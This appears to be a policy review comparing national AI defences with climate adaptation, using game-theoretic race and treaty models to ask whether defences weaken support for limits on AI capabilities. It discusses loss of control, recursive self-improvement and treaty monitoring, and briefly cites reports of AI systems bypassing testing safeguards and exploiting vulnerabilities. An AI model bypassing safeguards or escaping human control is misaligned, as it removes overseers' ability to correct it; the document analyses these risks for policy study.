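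Schwirplies (2015) argues in *Adaptation vs. climate protection* that private adaptation and climate protection depend on different factors and so can't be substitutes in an individual's decisions. Schwirplies tests this with data on more than 3,400 people in China, Germany and the United States. Even if this is true of households, it need not be true of a large country, whose emissions cuts noticeably reduce the climate damage it suffers.

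### Technologies that do both

Some technologies help a country adapt and cut emissions at once. Hötte and Jee looked for them in US patents, using the labels patent offices attach to climate technologies. Of 37,341 adaptation patents, 26 per cent also had a mitigation label.

| Type of adaptation | Patents that also serve mitigation | Share of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 3,276 | 70% |
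| Health | 3,668 | 22% |
| Agriculture | 1,768 | 22% |
| Water | 926 | 20% |
| Coastal | 71 | 8% |
| Forecasting and monitoring | 39 | 1% |

Thermal insulation keeps a building cool in a heatwave and saves energy. Air conditioning also protects people from heat, but it uses more energy. Desalination uses a lot of energy too, though some patented designs combine it with solar power.

Hötte and Jee think their results cast doubt on the common theoretical view that adaptation and mitigation are substitutes, though they don't claim to settle the general question. The overlap between the two is small for coastal protection, the models' standard example. Patents also measure invention rather than use, and earth dikes can be built without a patent.

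A technology can both reduce emissions and help a country adapt to climate change, yet still weaken the incentive to cut emissions in other ways. Insulation lowers a country's emissions directly, but it also makes the country less vulnerable to heat and so gives it less reason to close a coal-fired power station.

The running example shows how large the direct saving has to be. With two countries and γ = δ = 1/4, the ability to adapt raises each country's emissions from 0.667 to 0.8. If each unit of adaptation also directly removes a tenth of a unit of the country's own emissions, each country emits 0.745. If it removes a quarter of a unit, emissions return to 0.667, so adaptation reduces emissions overall only if it removes more than that. The patent labels don't record how much each technology saves, so we can't tell from them which case is more realistic.

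Patent trends give no sign that inventors have abandoned mitigation for adaptation. Mitigation patents, especially in energy and transport, have increased sharply since the 2000s, while most kinds of adaptation patents have not. In 2020, about 0.5 per cent of US patents were for adaptation, compared with more than 3 per cent for clean energy. But inventors respond to markets and public funding, so their choices don't show how a government with good defences would treat its emissions.

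Hötte and Jee also suggest that many adaptation inventions were by-products of other pressures. Infrastructure patents increased around the oil crisis of the 1970s, when high energy prices made insulation more valuable. An outside cause can therefore increase both adaptation and mitigation, even if neither encourages the other.

### Why doing more of both proves little

People who support cutting emissions often support adaptation too, and vice versa. In *Hand in hand*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai surveyed two European groups, of 616 and 309 people, and found that those willing to cut emissions were usually also willing to prepare for climate impacts. They had similar reasons for both, including the belief that climate change is real and dangerous. Both groups were convenience samples. Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation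 policies across Europe* that most large surveys focus on mitigation.

Countries might show the same pattern. Rich countries can afford both policies, capable governments can carry out both, and worried voters may demand both. The models are consistent with this. Suppose that in the running example climate damage matters four times as much to B as to A (γ is 1 for B and 1/4 for A), and that adaptation costs the same for both.

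| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions if neither can adapt | 0.778 | 0.111 |
| Emissions if both can adapt | 0.811 | 0.698 |
| Adaptation | 0.755 | 1.208 |

The ability to adapt has raised emissions in both countries, and by far more in B. But B still emits less than the other country and adapts more, so someone who compared the two only after they had adapted might naturally, but wrongly, conclude that adaptation and emissions cuts go together.

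To separate the two explanations, researchers need something that changes the cost of adaptation in one country without changing how much its people worry about the climate or what it costs them to cut emissions. If B's cost of adapting halved, for instance, B would raise its adaptation from 1.208 to 1.438 and its emissions from 0.698 to 0.820. A's emissions would fall from 0.811 to 0.798. If worry were the only link between the two policies, cheaper adaptation would leave B's emissions unchanged.

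A development bank might be able to test whether adaptation weakens emissions policy by offering cheap loans for flood defences to countries below a certain income. Countries just below the cut-off should resemble those just above it in most other ways, so a later difference in their emissions policies would probably be due to the loans. The bank would have to leave its lending for clean energy unchanged, and the loans would have to make additional defences cheaper, which a fixed grant does not do. A flood would not work as a test, because it makes people more worried as well as leading them to build walls.

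The countries would also have to be large emitters, or the models would predict almost no effect, and few countries that qualify for such loans emit that much. A new construction method that made sea walls much cheaper might provide a better test. Researchers could then compare large emitters that have long, low-lying coasts with those that don't, before and after the change. There are only a few such countries, though, so even this comparison could miss a modest effect.

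## How far national AI defences resemble climate adaptation

AI policy researchers have compared AI defences to climate adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from advanced AI. Society can change which AI capabilities exist or how they spread, as when a company declines to build a system with a dangerous ability or offers it only through a monitored online service. Society can also adapt, by reducing the harm from capabilities that exist and have spread. A footnote compares the first approach to cutting emissions and the second to adjusting to the climate change that happens anyway. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by one of the paper's authors, gives flood defences and new crops as climate equivalents of adapting to AI.

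Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three types. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or riskier for the user, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded. The table gives some of their examples.

| Risk | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Make interference a crime | Detect AI-generated content | Rerun the election in extreme cases |
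| Attacks on infrastructure | Cooperate to prosecute attackers | Find and patch security flaws | Keep backup power and repair plans |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Restrict automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human approval | Remove harmful AI systems from important roles |

The term "AI defences" covers all three types here, and "capability limits" are restrictions on development or spread that countries agree on.

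### Complements in which sense?

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on capabilities, because those controls have weaknesses. Training gets cheaper over time, so governments have more developers to watch. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an early language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can also remove or evade a model's safeguards, and thieves can steal the model. Restrictions block good uses too. Preventing a model from discussing virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and vaccine researchers.

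These are good reasons to use both approaches, which makes them complements in the everyday sense. But Bernardi and colleagues' own argument suggests they are substitutes in the narrower sense that economists use. They hope adaptation will let societies accept more open release of AI systems that would otherwise have to be restricted. This need not be a mistake, since in the climate models well-protected countries emit more even at the joint optimum.

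Limits can also affect how hard defences are to build. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release powerful systems in stages, which gives society more time to prepare. Furini and Bosello similarly argued that adapting to climate change may be easier when the change is slower. Limits that give countries more time to prepare could therefore lead them to build more defences.

But some defences need the capabilities that limits would restrict. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a cyberattack, some leading commercial models reportedly struggled to help because their safeguards restricted the analysis of real attack commands. According to EY, the company turned instead to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run without its developer's supervision. A strict limit on AI's cyber abilities could leave defenders without such help. Air conditioning is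 a similar case in climate adaptation, because it protects people from heat but can add to the emissions that limits would restrict.

### Who benefits from a defence

Keeping a hospital's patient records on a separate, well-guarded network protects the hospital as a dike protects a town, but does little for other countries. A patch for widely used software protects users everywhere once they install it. A vaccine falls in between, because any country with the recipe and a factory can make it, but each dose mainly protects the person who receives it.

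Even hardening a single network gives its neighbours some protection. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND (Jackson, 2026), compares AI incidents to fires and well-protected firms to firebreaks. The connections between firms also create a weakest-link problem, because a firm may see little point in protecting itself if an incident can reach it through a careless supplier.

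In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders to make it harder for terrorists to buy the materials for a pathogen. Screening in one country helps everyone, because a pathogen would cross borders, but a single supplier elsewhere could undo much of the benefit by skipping the checks.

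The main complaint about sea walls is that countries without them bear the consequences. Shared defences avoid this problem, but they don't preserve the incentive to accept limits. In the running climate example, if each country's wall protected both countries equally, each would emit 0.857 instead of 0.8, and each country's welfare would rise from 0.64 to 0.816. If AI defences work like patches, they could weaken the demand for limits more than private defences would, while still leaving everyone better off with respect to the harms they cover.

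### The worst harms

Defences cover some harms better than others. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack. In an AI-assisted disease outbreak, Jackson expects preparedness to help a country through the early phase, before other responses are available. Loss of control is harder to defend against, because removing a harmful AI system from an important role works only while people still have the power to remove it. Bernardi and colleagues use such a removal to illustrate their framework and do not claim that it would succeed.

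Developers' own safety methods may not fill the gap. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, sees no reliable proof that current methods will work for more powerful systems.

A made-up example shows how partial defences could affect a country's willingness to limit AI. Suppose that a further advance in AI would cause a country 10 units of expected harm, 6 from cyberattacks and 4 from loss of control. The country would accept a limit that prevented this harm but meant giving up 8 units of benefits. If better network security halves the harm from cyberattacks, the total falls to 7 and the country rejects the same limit, although loss of control is as likely as before. If loss of control would also cause 4 units of expected harm abroad, the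 limit would still prevent 11 units of harm worldwide, more than the 8 units of benefits lost.

The result depends on how harmful the country considers loss of control. If it put that harm at 100 instead of 4, halving the harm from cyberattacks would not change its decision.

Governments may also judge severe risks partly by the smaller incidents they have seen. In September 2026, a group of national leaders called for control of the most advanced AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) supports the appeal with recent cases in which AI systems bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Defences that prevented such incidents would do good but might also remove the evidence that persuades leaders to act on the larger danger.

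### Which comes first

Britain is building defences before any international limits exist. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, the testing of advanced AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The government intends to publish a national cyber defence plan on 9 December 2026 and hopes to reach an international agreement on AI during its 2027 G20 presidency.

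In the climate models, a country can commit itself to cutting emissions less by adapting first. But a defence has to last to act as a commitment, and many AI defences don't last. Security teams have to keep patching software and updating their monitoring as attackers get better tools. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of finding risks, responding and checking the results. Most of this work is temporary, so it is more like laying sandbags than building dikes. Exceptions include the manual controls that Jackson wants infrastructure operators to keep in case their AI systems fail.

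Other countries also have to know about a defence before they can respond to it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure to protect them from attack. This may protect the infrastructure well, but rivals won't respond to any defence that stays hidden.

Finally, the strategic wall works because other countries cut their emissions more when the country that built it cuts less. It is far from clear that a country would restrain its AI development because a well-defended rival was pressing ahead. In models of AI races, it could speed up instead.

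### Defences in a treaty

In the models, climate treaties that set adaptation levels work by limiting defences such as sea walls. The AI equivalent would be a promise to leave security flaws unpatched. Governments seem unlikely to sign such a promise, and inspectors could hardly check whether they kept it.

Agreements to share defences are more realistic. Governments and AI companies that signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026 committed to sharing information and developing early warning systems, including rapid alerts about emerging threats (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Their agreement resembles the treaty on adaptation research in Masoudi and Zaccour's climate model, where total emissions rise as more countries join. Countries that share good AI defences might likewise tolerate riskier AI systems.

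Countries could also be rewarded for accepting limits with access to defences, as in Li and Rus's proposal to reserve adaptation technology for treaty members. Members might get early access to the AI models that are best at finding security flaws. A company could enforce this by cutting off access to its model, but the threat would be weak if non-members could download a model almost as good. Withholding fixes for shared software from non-members would also leave members exposed, because their systems are connected. Britain is offering its AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, but its announcement doesn't require them to accept limits in return.

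### Defences as a reason to do without limits

Jackson argues that resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from AI incidents, can give a country an advantage over its rivals. The winner of a race to build advanced AI will spend many years receiving the benefits and bearing the costs of accidents and misuse. A slower country that handles incidents better could therefore end up ahead. Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower than the winner's.

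How large the advantage is depends on how much damage AI incidents do. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and incidents cause the winner losses of 98. The winner's net gain is then 2 a year and the runner-up's is 6.9, so a runner-up that starts five years late catches up in about two years. If incidents caused the winner losses of only 20 a year, the runner-up would need 400 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when AI does little damage.

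Resilience can give a country an advantage over its rivals, so it has a competitive reason to build defences, and perhaps to resist limits. Resilience is worth most when incidents are frequent and severe, so an agreement that made them rarer would shrink the resilient country's advantage. Jackson doesn't draw this conclusion and says the paper is not an argument against prevention. But the paper lists among the merits of resilience that it would "support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability". That is close to the effect critics of early sea walls feared.

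Kapoor and Narayanan go further and favour resilience over what they call extraordinary government intervention. They mean measures that act on anticipated harm, burden companies or people who didn't cause it, or bypass normal democratic procedures. Their main example is nonproliferation, which means stopping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading.

Their objection is partly practical. Nuclear controls can target enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The basic techniques are public, and downloadable models are only months behind the best. A government that wanted to stop the spread would need to license new models, restrict downloads and perhaps control where researchers could travel. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared.

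They also cite the history of encryption and computer security. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but courts and later administrations rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. When computer worms spread, firms and researchers improved browsers, tested software automatically and paid people who reported flaws, and governments did not respond by restricting access to the internet. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

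Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. They accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work well together, which the US government often fails to achieve.

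Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest for misuse by criminals and terrorists, where police, hospitals and software companies can all reduce the harm. It is weaker for loss of control, which the essay hardly discusses. If capability limits can't work, little is lost when support for them fades. But if an international agreement could slow the most dangerous systems by even a few months, that time might be valuable to the defenders Kapoor and Narayanan want to help.

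### Defences alongside limits

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China combine restraint with resilience. The proposal answers a rival strategy in which each country threatens to sabotage the other's AI projects if they come too close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mazarr thinks such threats would be hard to carry out and could start a war over ambiguous intelligence. The alternative has four parts:

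- pledges not to attack the other country's AI projects
- better intelligence about AI progress and risks
- enough investment in AI to avoid falling far behind
- strong defences throughout society

The defences are meant to make the pledges easier to keep. A country that expects to survive an AI-enabled attack has less reason to strike first. Mazarr compares this to the Cold War, when each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack and so had less to fear from waiting.

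Defences could plausibly support an agreement in this way, but the agreement is mainly about not attacking. Mazarr wants the United States to keep developing AI. The closest the proposal comes to a capability limit is cooperation on dangers that both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The same reasoning might extend to capability limits, since a country with good defences would lose less if its partner secretly broke the limits. Mazarr does not argue this, and such a country would also gain less from the limits.

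Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that defences cannot replace limits on AI. Krueger expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years unless policy changes, and thinks human extinction could then be more likely than not. In Krueger's view, other work on resilience is "meaningless if humanity goes extinct", so the priority should be an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

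Anyone who shares this view has little reason to stop supporting limits when networks become safer, as in the made-up example with a harm of 100. But the argument doesn't show that defences are useless, because Krueger does not regard extinction as certain. And defences could still weaken support for a ban among voters and ministers who worry mainly about cyberattacks, by making those attacks less damaging.

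Some spending helps a country both defend against AI and enforce limits on it. When a government institute tests a new model, it can warn hospitals and banks about what the model can do. The same skills would help inspectors check whether developers were complying with a limit. A country that cut its testing budget to protect support for limits would also make those limits harder to enforce.

### The limits under discussion

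Governments have so far discussed how developers should test and control their systems more than how capable those systems may become. The British government wants its proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, to contain four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage risks
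- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. A rule that people must always be able to step in might, taken literally, forbid some systems, but the announcement sets no capability level at which developers would have to stop.

Under the Paris Call, developers promise to disclose known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that there are no shared risk limits. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

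The September call had wider support among governments. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Proposals to stop development come mainly from outside government, including Krueger's proposed ban and the appeal in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

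### Do defences change support for limits?

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether investing in AI defences changes governments' or voters' support for capability limits. In their essays, Jackson, Mazarr, Krueger, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue about what countries should do, but they don't measure how support responds to such investment. Kapoor and Narayanan dislike restrictions, but they can't be reacting to finished defences, since they complain that governments have built too few.

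Britain's example shows only that a government can pursue both defences and an international agreement. Fear of AI could be driving both. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled, led the government to order a review of every department's defences. Burnham called for international guardrails in the same announcement. Climate surveys have the same problem, because worry about climate change could increase support for both adaptation and emissions cuts.

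Polls taken before and after Britain publishes its cyber defence plan would not settle the matter either, because the plan may reassure some voters but will also remind them of the attacks that made it necessary.

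## Models of AI races and agreements

A made-up example with two states shows how defences could weaken support for limits. A state that races to build advanced AI gains 7 but adds 5 of expected harm to each state, including itself. A state therefore gains a net 2 by racing, whatever the other does. Both race, and each ends up with 7 − 10 = −3. If neither raced, each would have zero, so each would gain 3 from an agreement not to race.

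Now give each state national defences that remove a share d of the harm it suffers. The agreement is then worth

10(1 − d) − 7

to each state, which falls to zero when d is 0.3. If their defences are any better than that, both states prefer the race. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores what the defences cost.

Add a third state that has no defences and gains nothing from the race. It suffers 10 of harm whenever the other two race.

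| Share of harm removed by defences | Each racing state | Undefended third state | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −10 | −16 |
| 0.2 | −1 | −10 | −12 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −10 | −6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | −10 | 0 |

When defences remove between 30 and 80 per cent of the harm, the two racing states do better than they would under an agreement, but the three states together do worse.

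Defences matter less if they can't stop most of the harm. Suppose 4 of every 5 units of harm come from dangers that no national defence can reduce, such as loss of control. Even perfect protection against the rest would leave each state with 8 units of harm when both race, so the agreement would still be worth at least 1 unit to each.

If only one state has defences, the other may have to pay it to stop racing. A state whose defences halve its harm gets 2 from the race, while its undefended rival gets −3. Both would gain from an agreement in which the rival paid between 2 and 3. If the defences removed more than 60 per cent of the harm, no payment would satisfy both states.

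Defences also make cheating more tempting. Suppose the states play this game every year and race permanently after one breach. Without defences, an agreement holds if each state values next year's payoff at least 40 per cent as much as this year's. If defences remove a fifth of the harm, that threshold rises to 75 per cent. In the two-country climate example, adaptation barely changed the threshold, because protected countries also agreed to smaller cuts and so had less to gain by cheating. An AI agreement that allowed more development as defences improved might hold together better than a complete ban on racing.

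### When the harm is larger

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses a game with the same structure. Two companies or countries each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. If the harm from one racer is more than the benefit of racing, neither starts. If the harm is between half the benefit and the whole of it, both start and both end up worse off. If it is less than half the benefit, both start and both gain.

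Defences can therefore create a dilemma where there was none. Suppose racing still brings a state 7, but each state that races does 10 of harm to both. Neither would race, whatever the other did, and each would have zero. If defences halved the harm to 5, both would race and each would end up with −3, which is worse than having no defences.

In these examples, two racers do twice as much harm as one. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, so a second racer adds no risk. Conitzer compares the two states to tenants who light candles in a house that may be highly flammable. With an expected harm of 10, neither state wants to race alone, but if one races, the other may as well race too. If defences removed more than 30 per cent of this harm, each state would race whatever the other did, and both would gain. Conitzer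 thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes.

Some AI researchers already treat better defences as part of the case for starting recursive self-improvement. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The organisers asked the group to list the conditions under which starting would make sense, and the suggestions included reducing cyber vulnerabilities. The group was sceptical about starting at all, and Conitzer finds that condition unsatisfying because nobody yet understands the risks.

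### Pacing alongside a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g < 1. The threshold represents progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, or how well institutions have prepared.

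Let D be the distance between the more advanced firm's capability and the threshold. The risk of disaster at any moment is

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

There is no risk at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk may jump by λ₀, and φ(D) then stays flat or rises with distance at a rate that never increases. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's rises. The firms can both race at full speed or pace, which means advancing together at the speed of the threshold. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant level of risk that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual risk does.

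| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get when both race instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down while its rival races also loses ground to that rival.

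When safety advances faster, both cutoffs fall. If α is 2 and β is 1, for example, they fall from 0.5 and 1 when g is 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2 when g is 0.9. Faster safety progress therefore favours pacing, though it may not rule out racing. If risk starts at zero and rises in proportion to the firms' distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous by reducing that distance. With the same α and β and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium at any safety speed if each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard.

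A higher shared threshold lets both firms develop further without risk, so they can make progress while pacing. A private defence doesn't make any further development safe for both firms, but it reduces its owner's risk when the frontier is above the threshold, which makes racing more attractive to that firm.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms face the same risk, but their reasoning suggests what would happen if one firm had a private defence. Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 1.2. Pacing is then the only equilibrium. If one firm's defences protected it from two thirds of disasters, its hazard would fall to 0.4 while its rival's stayed at 1.2. The protected firm would then do better by racing forever than by pacing forever, whatever its rival did. If both firms' hazard fell to 0.4, pacing would be possible again only if the threshold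 advanced at 0.6 or faster.

The model assumes firms care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might extend to competition between the United States and China. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

### Treaties that a state could break in secret

Secret cheating is also the main danger in Aarne and Petrie's (2025) model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose security hardware on AI chips that would let countries check how others use the chips. In their model, two states or blocs have a treaty, and either can break it secretly to gain a lead. Once the other side finds out, both race.

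Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth U, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth zero. Let P be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the side that cheats first wins if there is no catastrophe. The treaty is stable if

U × (1 − P) × q < 1.

The treaty is therefore more stable when it removes a larger risk of catastrophe. In Aarne and Petrie's example, U is 1.5 and P is 10 per cent, so neither side cheats unless it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. They think monitoring could detect cheating quickly enough to make such good odds unlikely.

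If P is high enough, neither side would cheat even if it were sure to win. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold for P as 1/U, but their condition implies 1 − 1/U, which is one third in the example.

Aarne and Petrie don't include national defences, but their formula gives some idea of the effect defences might have. If defences halved the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance of winning needed to make cheating worthwhile would fall only from 74 to 70 per cent. If they halved a risk of 30 per cent, the chance needed would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. Defences would therefore weaken the treaty more when the risk of catastrophe is higher.

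Defences could also limit what the winner can do to the loser. If they let the loser keep 0.3 and reduced the winner's payoff from 1.5 to 1.2, then with P at 10 per cent a side would need about a 90 per cent chance of winning before it cheated, so the treaty would be more stable. If the loser kept 0.3 but the winner still got 1.5, the figure would fall to 68 per cent, because cheating would be less risky.

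### A pause in each state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

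Depending on these values, the model has four possible outcomes:

- both states pause, whatever they expect of each other
- each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so
- both race
- the leading state pauses while the other races to catch up

The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally advanced states, with moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ = 0.2).

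| Winner's advantage (W) | Lowest C at which a mutual pause is stable | Lowest C at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 1.22 |

Defences could undermine a mutual pause by lowering C or support it by lowering W. Suppose that C and W are both 1, so a pause is stable if the states trust each other. If defences lower C to 0.5, the pause fails and both states race. But if they also lower W to 0.7, for instance by making it harder for the winner to attack the loser's networks, the pause is stable again. This is an inference from the formulas, since Roussel and colleagues do not model defences.

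Defences may weaken a mutual pause more if the state that is behind has them than if the leader does. When W is 1 and the leader would win 73 per cent of the time if both states raced, the leader will keep to the pause however small C is, but the other state will do so only if C is at least 1.57. The model gives both states the same C, but national defences could lower it in only one of them.

Governments act on the harm they expect, which may differ from the true risk. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently little room for a moratorium, but that growing concern among experts, voters and governments is creating more. Defences that reassured people could slow or reverse this trend.

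Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states would already prefer restraint if they trusted their rivals to do the same. The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a race could provoke a war, and losing control of such a powerful system would be disastrous. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if neither races, while a state that races alone gets 2. With a gap that wide, modest defences would not make cheating worthwhile.

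By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that once an AI race has begun, the severity of a possible catastrophe doesn't affect a country's decision whether to deploy first. In its two-country model, the first to deploy advanced AI takes nearly all the benefits, while a catastrophe would harm both countries equally, whoever caused it. Each country therefore faces the same harm from a catastrophe whether or not it deploys first. By the same reasoning, defences that made a catastrophe less harmful would not speed up the race, because fear of catastrophe was not slowing it down.

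The disagreement is about whether a country can reduce the danger by holding back. In Tan's model it can't, because its rival is expected to deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose before the race begins. There, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. If both models are right, defences are most likely to weaken restraint before a race starts.

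### Protection inside and outside an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development and pay to monitor each other. Each country can advance in secret, and the other can resume development if it finds out in time. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring the agreement needs. An agreement is possible only if this monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

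In Gan's main example, the agreement works only if a country has at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance. The country has 12 months at the start, but countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a cheat could catch up faster and the time to respond shrinks. The agreement stops working after about 19 months.

The next table compares two kinds of protection. Gan models safety research that both countries carry out only while they comply with the agreement. The last row applies Gan's formulas to defences that cut the risk of catastrophe by 30 per cent whether or not there is an agreement.

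| | Risk if neither country advances | Risk if one does | Risk if both do | Response time needed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 10% | 20% | 40% | 6.9 |
| Safety research under the agreement | 6.8% | 20% | 40% | 5.4 |
| Defences that always work | 7% | 14% | 28% | 12.2 |

Safety research under the agreement makes cooperation more valuable, and the agreement lasts until about month 25. Defences that always work also make a race less dangerous, so countries gain less by cooperating and more by cheating. They would need slightly more than the 12 months available at the start, so the agreement would never begin.

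Protection may therefore support limits if countries lose it when they break the agreement. Li and Rus's proposal to share adaptation technology only with treaty members relies on the same idea.

Defences could help an agreement if a race would otherwise be extremely dangerous. Gan also runs the model with an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe when both countries race. At first, a country that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Safety research makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. Good defences might also make the threat credible by reducing the danger of a race.

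### What the models leave out

Gan treats the growth of computing power as fixed, but acknowledges that a pause could change how much countries invest, which could change how quickly one catches up with the other. Gan also solves for one review date at a time and does not model repeated renewals or renegotiation.

Investment in defences raises a similar problem. A country could harden its networks during a pause and then have less to fear from a race when the agreement came up for renewal, much as a country that builds a sea wall early commits itself to smaller emissions cuts. To test this, a model would have to let countries choose their defences during the agreement.

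No published model appears to treat national AI defences as a private good and work out how they affect support for capability limits. In the race models reviewed in Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), players choose how fast to develop AI or how much to invest in making it safe. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies a defender that pays to find and repair security flaws. When either finding or repairing flaws becomes cheap enough, the defender's best choice is to invest until attacking is no longer worthwhile. But that model concerns an attacker and a defender, not states deciding whether to limit AI.

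*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closer by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. If defences lowered ψ, a country would still gain as much security from its own progress, so its incentive to race would stay the same. But it would lose less from its rival's progress, so an agreement in which both sides slowed down would be worth less to it.
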